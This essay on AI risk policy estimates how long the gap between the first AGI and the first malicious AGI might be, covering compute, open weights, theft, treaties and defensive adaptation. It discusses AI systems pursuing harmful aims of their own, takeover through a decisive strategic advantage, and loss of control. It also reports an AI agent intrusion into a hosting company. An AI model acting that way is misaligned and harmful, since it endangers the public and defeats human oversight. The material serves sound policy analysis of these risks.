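# From the first AGI to the first malicious AGI: compute, open models and the time left for defence

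## What the interval is and what sets its length

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A malicious AGI is one that acts to harm people, either because its user directs it to or because its own aims lead it to. The interval between the first AGI and the first malicious AGI is the time in which people could study what an AGI can do and protect themselves before facing a malicious one. Estimates of its length range from zero to years.

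An AGI can be malicious because of its own aims or because of the people using it, and the two call for different precautions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic risk, lists failure to control powerful AI separately from misuse by rogue actors. Keeping an AGI away from terrorists stops them from misusing it but doesn't protect against an AGI whose own aims are harmful.

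### Why neither date is sharp

The interval starts with the first AGI, but there is no agreed test for when that has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. The paper splits human cognition into ten domains, following a standard theory in psychometrics, gives each domain a tenth of the marks, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have overtaken both, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

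Researchers call a profile like that jagged. If AGI means parity in every domain, a system with even one gap does not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, rules out the 2025 systems for this reason. The date of the first AGI therefore depends on the definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten cognitive faculties and distinguishes a system that beats the median person in all of them from one that reaches the 99th percentile in all of them. These two systems could arrive at very different times.

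The claims of 2026 are no clearer. OpenAI announced "the AGI era" with its model GPT-6 Astra, and experts disagreed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In November, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written by an entrepreneurship professor with early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, defined AGI as an AI that equals most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judged the model "almost" there. The model produced a business plan that would have impressed the professor if a team of MBA students had written it. It also wrote a clever research paper, which ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The same month, an Anthropic mathematician said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence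 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that fully autonomous driving still does not exist, although most teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

Because AI capabilities are uneven, a model may become dangerous before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, does not require long-term memory or an editor's judgement. It is therefore more useful for defenders to know when models gain a particular harmful ability than when they reach AGI, and such an ability is also easier to test for than generality.

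Secrecy makes the date even harder to establish. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) records that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and finished its Voice Engine more than a year before the public could use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must tell the public. Longer periods of secrecy are plausible. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 AI researchers gave a clear answer when asked what laboratories would do with models able to carry out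 AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but these researchers know the incentives at first hand.

The end of the interval is no easier to date, since nobody would announce a malicious AGI. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation, published on August 26, identified the main driver as IM1, a research model that existed only inside OpenAI and was undergoing a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards. Whether or not IM1 counts as an AGI or as malicious, the case shows the difficulty, because outsiders had to wait after the intrusion for an account of what had caused it.

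### Training a model and running one

Much of the disagreement over the interval is about hardware. A modern AI model is a very large artificial neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets the values of these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, gives the example of a model that sees "Pleased to meet" and outputs "you". After each batch of text, the computers calculate how each weight should change to improve the prediction, and adjust it. A later phase, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success.

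Training takes thousands of specialised processors (GPUs) at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days of pretraining, then about 10,500 for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters behind the most capable models may hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

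A developer with fewer chips would have to train for much longer. By simple division, Beam's pretraining would take almost six years on 64 processors of the same kind. The processors also have to work in step. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, models the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 2,048 processors, the size of the cluster used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In that set-up, the cluster processes 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each update of the weights, and the processors must exchange results before they can continue. This requires costly links between them, which in Beam's case carry 1.8 terabytes a second for each processor within a rack. The same number of gaming computers scattered across a city would be a poor substitute because they would lack such links.

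Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. The weights stay fixed and each running copy, or instance, works independently, so the hardware only has to hold the weights and pass text through them. The larger of OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor, Commey notes, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory. *AI Mindmeld* (2026) trained an add-on for Kimi K2.6 on eight processors in 12 hours, which suggests that one copy of that model fits on a machine of about that size. Bigger models need more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which is more than a hobbyist could run at home but only about a hundredth of what Beam's developers used for pretraining. Running a workforce of thousands of copies would take more hardware than running one, however, and how many copies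 a hostile actor would need is disputed.

### Four routes to a hostile system

Because running an AGI costs so much less than training one, the quickest way to a malicious AGI may be to let somebody else train it. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and train away the model's refusals. In Commey's comparison of five releases, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing it, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, and the developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published on the day of the announcement. A developer cannot recall published weights, but the interval does not end until someone finds the hardware and puts the model to harmful use.

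If the developer keeps the weights private, someone may steal them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The training methods are also a target. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, an essay by Asya Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, raises the possibility of extorting these methods from researchers.

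A later developer can also train an AGI from scratch, without anyone's leave. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment *i* as

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

where *f_h* turns money into computation and *f_a* turns computation into performance. Cheaper chips raise the first function and better methods raise the second. The investment needed to reach any fixed level of performance therefore falls, at a rate that researchers have tried to measure, and more and more actors can afford it. They call this the access effect. Theft, or training on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), hurries the process along. The forum post *Is the cat out of the bag?* makes the point that followers can do without either, because the price of computation keeps dropping anyway.

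The remaining possibility is that the first AGI is itself hostile, in which case the technology doesn't have to spread and the interval is zero. A laboratory might recognise that its model is uncontrollable and decide not to deploy it, but as Pilz and colleagues point out, falling costs would still bring the same kind of model within reach of less careful developers.

The interval ends when the first of the four routes succeeds, so its length is the shortest of the four times. Within a single route, the times for successive steps add up, as with stealing the weights, then setting up hardware, then mounting an attack. Commey models how soon various actors obtain a substitute for an AI system that its developer withholds, and gives a formula for competing routes. If each route has a constant chance per month of succeeding, independent of the rest, the monthly rates add, and the expected wait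 is one divided by their sum.

Slowing down a slow route adds little to the interval while a fast one stays open. Suppose, using invented figures, that retraining would take 36 months on average, theft 24 and publication 6. The expected interval is 1/(1/36 + 1/24 + 1/6), or about 4.2 months. Making retraining take three times as long lengthens the interval to only 4.6 months, whereas keeping the weights unpublished lengthens it to 14.4.

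The formula wrongly assumes that the routes are independent. A leak of training methods, for example, makes retraining quicker for everyone at once. The formula also cannot cover a hostile first AGI, because that route has no monthly rate. If the chance that the first AGI is hostile is one in ten, the chance that the interval is zero is at least one in ten, however well the developer guards the file.

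### From the interval to the defence window

An interval of a year gives defenders less than a year to start work, because they must first notice the danger and then have enough time left to build protection and install it where it is needed. The defence window is the part of the interval that begins when defenders learn of the danger and ends at the last moment when they could start work and still finish in time.

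Suppose, for illustration only, that the interval is 12 months, and that defenders need 3 months to notice a dangerous ability and 6 months to deploy protection against it. They have 3 months to spare, so they can start deploying as late as the end of the sixth month. If the laboratory keeps quiet for six months, the length of time OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house, they have no time to spare. If the interval turns out to be 8 months, protection arrives a month late.

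The time to notice can also be negative, if defenders foresee an ability before it appears. Toner calls the gap between leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do, and she observes that a clear forecast lets this period begin earlier. In the earlier illustration, defenders who foresaw the ability 3 months ahead would have 9 months to spare.

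Treating these lengths as fixed overstates the defenders' chances. If the 12 months and the 6 months are instead averages, with a constant chance of finishing each month, as in Commey's model, defenders who begin after 3 months finish first only about 52% of the time. Commey also considers a harsher case, in which selected defenders get a model a year before its public release but need two years on average to deploy protection, while adversaries find a substitute elsewhere in three months on average. The defenders then finish first about 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve their chances.

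A head start helps when defenders can use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives its newest system to a defender while the attacker stays one generation behind. In this calibrated game, the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26, so most of the attacks still happen. The effect is harder to measure in real deployment. A software patch protects nobody until developers have tested and shipped it and users have installed it, and Commey lists the time from access to working protection among the quantities that remain unmeasured. The 6 months in the illustration is therefore the figure with the least evidence.

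### Years, months, or weeks and nothing

The work of Pilz and colleagues supports an interval of years. Large investors in compute encounter dangerous abilities first. The improvements that later let others reach those abilities also move the leaders further ahead, so the leaders can use stronger models for defence. This estimate assumes that training compute stays scarce, methods stay secret, and nobody publishes or loses the weights.

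An interval of months fits Toner's argument better. She says that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later, and that openly available equivalents of leading models follow after months or years. Commey reports that by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber tests. Toner would use that time to prepare, and she excludes takeover by AI itself from her argument.

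Bergal describes a world in which the interval lasts only weeks or does not exist. Either a great many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, or safe AGI comes first but cannot protect against the unsafe AGI that soon follows. She thinks this is most likely if safe AGI is much harder to engineer than unsafe AGI, software rather than compute limits progress, and organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

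## The case for a head start of years

The case for a long interval is that only a few companies and states may be able to afford to train an AGI, and they may keep their methods and weights secret. Everyone else would then have to wait until training becomes cheap enough.

### How a larger budget buys time

Training costs fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer can use such a saving to get the same result for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or a better result for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Any improvement in chips or algorithms has both effects, so an advance that brings last year's best model within reach of a small company also lets the largest investors train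 a better one.

The paper follows large investors who try to build the most capable models, companies that train models on a moderate budget, and individuals or academics with little to spend. A model gains some ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to reach that level. As costs fall, the large investors reach it, then the mid-sized companies, and eventually the individuals. By then, the large investors have moved on to abilities that nobody else has. If X is dangerous, the large investors encounter it first. They may still be surprised, because performance (how well a model predicts text, for instance) improves smoothly while the abilities that come with it can appear abruptly.

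Pilz and colleagues put no numbers on their curves, but invented ones show what the lead depends on. Suppose that training a model with X costs $6.4 billion today and that the cost halves every year. A leader with $1.6 billion to spend reaches X after two years, a smaller developer with $100 million after six, and an individual with $100,000 after about 16. In general, if the cost halves every *T* years, the smaller developer follows the leader after

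*T* × log₂(leader's budget ÷ smaller developer's budget)

years, which here is 1 × log₂ 16, or four. Because of the logarithm, making the leader's budget twice as large relative to the other adds only one year. If costs halved every six months instead, the lead would shrink from four years to two. A big difference in spending therefore buys years only if costs fall slowly enough.

### Relaxing the assumptions

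The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and that nobody uses a model someone else has trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Spending has grown fastest among leading developers: OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Both trends favour the leader. Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because it permanently gives others the full ability. The table applies these changes to the invented example, one at a time.

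| Change to the example | Leader reaches X | Smaller developer reaches X | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Leader's budget doubles every year | Year 1 | Year 6 | 5 years |
| Leader keeps methods secret, so the smaller developer's costs halve only every two years | Year 2 | Year 12 | 10 years |
| Leader publishes the weights at once | Year 2 | Year 2, if it can run the model | None |

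The leader's growing budget lengthens the lead only because the leader reaches X sooner. The smaller developer still reaches X in year 6, so the world learns of the danger earlier but has to be ready by the same date. Keeping methods secret postpones that date, so the case for a head start of years depends on secrecy at least as much as on scarce chips.

The head start also depends on the leading developers noticing what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues concede that developers who don't test rigorously may miss a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use. Some dangerous abilities also don't need much compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. If a similar tool could help to design a weapon, the largest investors might have no head start.

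### Treating chips like uranium

A government that accepts this model will want to protect the lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a nonproliferation plan aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It covers chips, information and the models that companies offer to the public.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI processor is. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and the owner would have to report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the disposal of old ones. Changes to the chips' built-in software could help. A chip can estimate its location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from the time signals take to reach it from known landmarks, and could shut down if it had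 been moved to a country where it wasn't allowed. It could also refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a secret training cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though not to be perfect.

Their plan for protecting information is deliberately modest. They want laboratories to protect weights and research ideas from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. They think keeping out a superpower is implausible, because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think public release could be much more dangerous than theft by a rival state, because it gives everyone access to the model. They suggest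 an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The remaining safeguards apply to models that a company runs on its own computers. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check customers' identities before it allows, say, a virologist to ask about pathogens. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards before one succeeded. None of these safeguards works if the weights are stolen or leaked, so they all depend on the company's security.

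Hendrycks and colleagues model the plan on controls over fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Like fissile material, AI chips are physical objects that few can make. Their quantity also matters, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its results on standard tests. Enemies have cooperated over such materials before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. China and the United States have a similar shared interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists.

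The access effect is the weak point of the analogy. The computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not halve every year or two. Inspectors would therefore have to track smaller and smaller clusters to keep the same ability out of reach. The correlation between computation and model quality doesn't resolve this problem, because it doesn't show how much computation next year's developers will need to match this year's best models. Weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so a thief can leave the original in place and make as many further copies as he likes.

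### Lengthening the interval by treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would rather stop the most dangerous work altogether. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, but they hope that governments will eventually use it for a halt lasting years or even decades, until researchers know how to make very capable systems safe.

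*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the number of operations in a training run, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. Similar ideas were already circulating. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a threshold by restricting hardware supply or making large clusters unusable without authorisation.

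Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A cap on operations deals with only half of the access effect. Cheaper chips wouldn't let a developer do more under the cap, because it limits operations rather than spending, but better algorithms would. If the research ban held, algorithmic progress would slow or stop too. In the invented example, a smaller developer whose costs no longer fell would never reach X.

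A halt that begins before anybody has trained an AGI postpones the start of the interval, which still helps if defenders use the extra years. If the halt begins afterwards, it lengthens the interval, provided that the existing AGI stays secure. Pilz and colleagues add that a pause works best while few developers have the dangerous ability, because the longer it lasts, the more developers can afford to break it.

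Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic. Armies want exactly the abilities that would trigger it, and without a way to check compliance each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on. Scher and colleagues therefore make verification central to their draft agreement, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear facilities are easy to recognise, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical in function. Inspectors would therefore need to look deep into both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think that a smaller group of leading states and companies might at least agree on standards that make military systems recognisable.

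### Turning a lead into lasting protection

Even a short lead could be enough, according to an older argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough for complete world domination. According to a reader's 2020 blog summary of the relevant chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine that became superintelligent a few months before any other might have time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge. A benign singleton could stop anyone from ever building a malicious AGI, but if the singleton was not benign, a malicious AGI would already exist.

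Critics found it unrealistic that one project could leap so far ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that gradual progress could produce the same result, though he argued by analogy with historical cases and presented this as, at best, one consideration among many. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues that hundreds of millions of AGIs working on AI research might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a single year. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the same work, he compares the military consequences of such a lead to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war.

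A leader could also use some of its lead to work on safety. *AGI as National Security*, a set of reader's notes on Aschenbrenner's essay, reports his view that a healthy lead is years rather than months, because this leaves a margin for safety and stability. A developer two years ahead could stop for a year to test and repair its system and still be a year ahead. If it were only two months ahead, it would lose first place. Keeping a long lead requires secrecy, and Aschenbrenner complained that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought. A forum post, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, counts his reliance on locked-up secrets as the essay's one clear miss, because capable AI spread anyway, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. This is serious evidence against the forecast but weaker evidence against the plan, which depended on a level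 of security that Aschenbrenner himself said the laboratories lacked.

Domination would be hard to achieve even with a secure lead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block all of them in flight. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. The leading country therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed country to shut down its AI projects. Trying to achieve domination is itself dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage an American project that aimed at dominance. The MIRI researchers list five conditions for such a project to succeed: keeping a large lead, avoiding sabotage or escalation, preventing the technology from spreading, controlling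 the AI, and converting technical superiority into stable international control. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about a third.

### When a fixed level of ability is enough

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who acquire weapons of mass destruction with AGI's help. A lead over other developers may do little against them, because many kinds of harm require only a fixed level of ability, not an advantage over others. In the invented example, the smaller developer has X in year 6 no matter how far ahead the leader is by then. The better model tends to win in stock trading or a lawsuit, where each side gains by beating the other, but someone who wants to make a toxin needs only a model that is good enough for the task.

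The leader's advantage then matters only if it can make X harmless. Software offers the best prospects, since a stronger model could find the flaws in a program before weaker models exploit them. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems may run with unrepaired flaws for years or decades, because the operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. The outlook seems worse in biology, where Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

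A lead can also lose its value when further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. If an ability to attack levelled off in the same way, the leader's only remaining advantage would be its larger stock of chips, which would let it run more copies of its model in defence. It might need legal permission to use those copies, since they would have to enter other people's networks and perhaps read private messages to protect people from manipulation.

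For these reasons, Pilz and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, tell governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widely available. Toner would also put the effort there. Some protection doesn't depend on having the better model. If companies that make DNA to order screen every request, and governments control the sale of certain laboratory equipment, a person with a cheap copy of X still has to get past those controls to obtain the materials.

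## The case for a short window used to adapt

Some people who worry about cheap, dangerous AI think that governments and developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, or perhaps a couple of years, but can't prevent it. They therefore see lasting control as the wrong aim and think everyone should use the delay to prepare.

Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, made this case in a 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues' nonproliferation plan. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, there are enough terrorists that somebody will try, and society has no reliable way of stopping them. But she doesn't accept that only strict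 and indefinite controls on access can manage this threat. She thinks such controls would fail and would also take away a good deal of people's freedom.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do, or it can target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner's argument depends on costs moving in opposite directions for the two targets. Each generation of leading models costs more to train than the last, so a government following the race to AGI has only a few huge projects to watch. But any given capability gets cheaper to reach, and because of this access effect, a government trying to contain that capability has more people to watch every year.

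In an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner gives the example of DeepSeek. It didn't move the frontier, but it matched, at a lower price, what some American companies had achieved a month or two earlier, or six to nine months earlier when comparing the underlying base models.

The same measure can therefore work against one target and fail against the other. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but they can reduce the number of players able to build a world-class cluster. Toner is similarly pessimistic about using controls built into the chips against terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

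She extends the uranium analogy to show how controls under a fixed-capability policy would become both more intrusive and less effective. If engineers kept finding ways to build a nuclear weapon with less uranium and less enrichment, the traces in ordinary soil would eventually be enough, and anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect. In the interview, she imagines international inspectors visiting a farmhouse because of the uranium under its couple of acres.

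The comparison shows where such controls end up but not how soon. If an ability took 30 years to come within reach of someone working in a basement, inspections might be well worth having for most of that time. Toner's objection therefore depends on how quickly costs fall, and she directs it mainly at controls meant to last longer than a couple of years. She also disagrees with open-source advocates who think it is enough to show that nonproliferation would be draconian and wouldn't work. If AI that could help kill millions is coming and nobody can contain it, people will need some other form of protection.

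### Making the buffer longer

Toner instead proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability.

Developers can push back the end of the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while. Toner favours this kind of limited, targeted nonproliferation. Researchers can bring forward the start of the buffer by forecasting better. One method is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, a 2025 product, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun and that work on protection should start.

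In the earlier illustration of the defence window, defenders who foresaw an ability three months ahead had nine months to spare. Delaying open release by three months would give them 12, if nothing else ended the interval sooner. A forecast that came three months earlier, or protection that took three months less to install, would have the same effect. Unlike a forecast, a delay keeps a useful model from honest users, but a forecast may be wrong or ignored.

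The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time for cyber defenders to prepare. AISI has in mind defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. Toner's buffer is useful to a wider group, because much of the work she proposes doesn't require a leading model or any AI at all.

For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, incentives to build each new ability into widely used defensive software before attackers have it, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, besides screening DNA orders, she suggests developing a universal flu vaccine and broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring outbreaks more closely. She says she isn't an expert in either field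 and offers these only as a sketch. In the interview she adds ordinary police work, such as the FBI detecting plots early.

Toner doesn't expect the transition to be safe, and she calls it naive to assume that all will be well because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Even if that proves true in the long run, a teenager in a basement can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure providers can update their very old code. Even the best model doesn't help a water-treatment plant until somebody turns it into a tool its staff can use. She thinks people will respond better if they see this as a dangerous period to get through rather than a permanent condition.

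### Where the strategy could fail

The buffer may be too short. Toner says she wouldn't much like our chances if several new kinds of attack became possible within a few years, alongside economic upheaval, geopolitical turmoil and a risk of losing control of AI. Even one threat could be too much if infrastructure operators' security practices proved extremely hard to change.

A new technique might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, since everyone would already have the weights and need only the technique. Waiting a year before publishing each new model doesn't guard against this, because it doesn't affect models published earlier.

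The strategy is also not meant for an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. Nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people. Toner sees the adaptation buffer as a variation on how societies usually cope with a long-familiar problem, new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools.

This limit explains some of the disagreement over nonproliferation. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, are at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists, and expect AI to advance so fast that controls would matter only for a short time. They want steps close to those she favours, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

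### Interrupting an attack at more than one point

Toner explains why time matters but only sketches the measures to take. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to look for them. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, taking as given that the ability exists and how far it has spread.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes five steps that lead to a disaster: somebody develops an AI ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, through avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely by making it harder or threatening punishment. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy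 limits the damage if it does.

One of their worked cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Without AI, states have already used cyberattacks to cut off power in Ukrainian cities and damage nuclear facilities in Iran. Bernardi and colleagues fear that AI could give small groups a similar ability, and that these groups would be more willing to use it because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. Avoidance includes international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders already inside a network. For defence, operators can share information about attacks and use AI to find and repair flaws. The remedies are backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims, and drills for restarting the power grid.

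These measures can make up for each other's weaknesses. The expected damage in a year is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. With ten attempts, a 20% chance of success and $1 billion of damage per success, that comes to $2 billion. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved one of these factors, the total would fall to $250 million. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that attackers don't switch to weaker targets, though real attackers would. The threat of punishment may also do little to deter the groups that fear it least, but a backup generator works whatever the attacker's motives and whichever model he used.

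Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating three steps: assessing the risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Early information makes this easier. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. But societies can be very slow to act even on clear information. Measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. The framework helps people think of possible measures but doesn't show which would be ready in time, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that the measures they list are good ones.

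They also apply it to loss of control, where Toner is less hopeful. In their example, companies, governments and armies gradually hand over more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes work, require human approval for certain decisions, and remove an AI decision-maker that does harm. These measures would work only if people still had the power to take those decisions back, which an openly hostile AGI might not allow.

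### Whether open models should wait

Toner favours a modest delay before powerful models become openly available, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. Others who want society to adapt think holding models back is a mistake, because defenders need them too.

The dispute became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release Mythos to the public, but through Project Glasswing it gave access and $100 million in free credits to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before others found them. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* that all the alternatives were vastly worse.

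Supporters of delay stress that an open release is irreversible. AISI notes that once the weights are public, a developer can no longer repair the safeguards, block a user or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, adds that existing governance systems aren't equipped for this, though it also credits open models with enabling breakthrough research. A mistaken release can't be undone, whereas delaying by mistake loses some months of useful work. Such a release would also favour whoever can adapt fastest. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous abilities, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

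A ban on release doesn't have to be permanent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a tiered system in which evaluators assess a model's abilities and decide whether it would be safe to release under current conditions. A model that is too dangerous today could become safe to publish once protection had improved. The length of the delay would then depend on what defenders had done during it.

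Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, thinks that restrictions on AI models mostly hurt defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more processors, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Better tools would also help defenders more than they would help skilled, well-funded attackers, who can already break into any organisation they like. The companies that run closed models watch for misuse, so attackers are unlikely to rely on those models, and keeping them from the public mainly keeps them from defenders.

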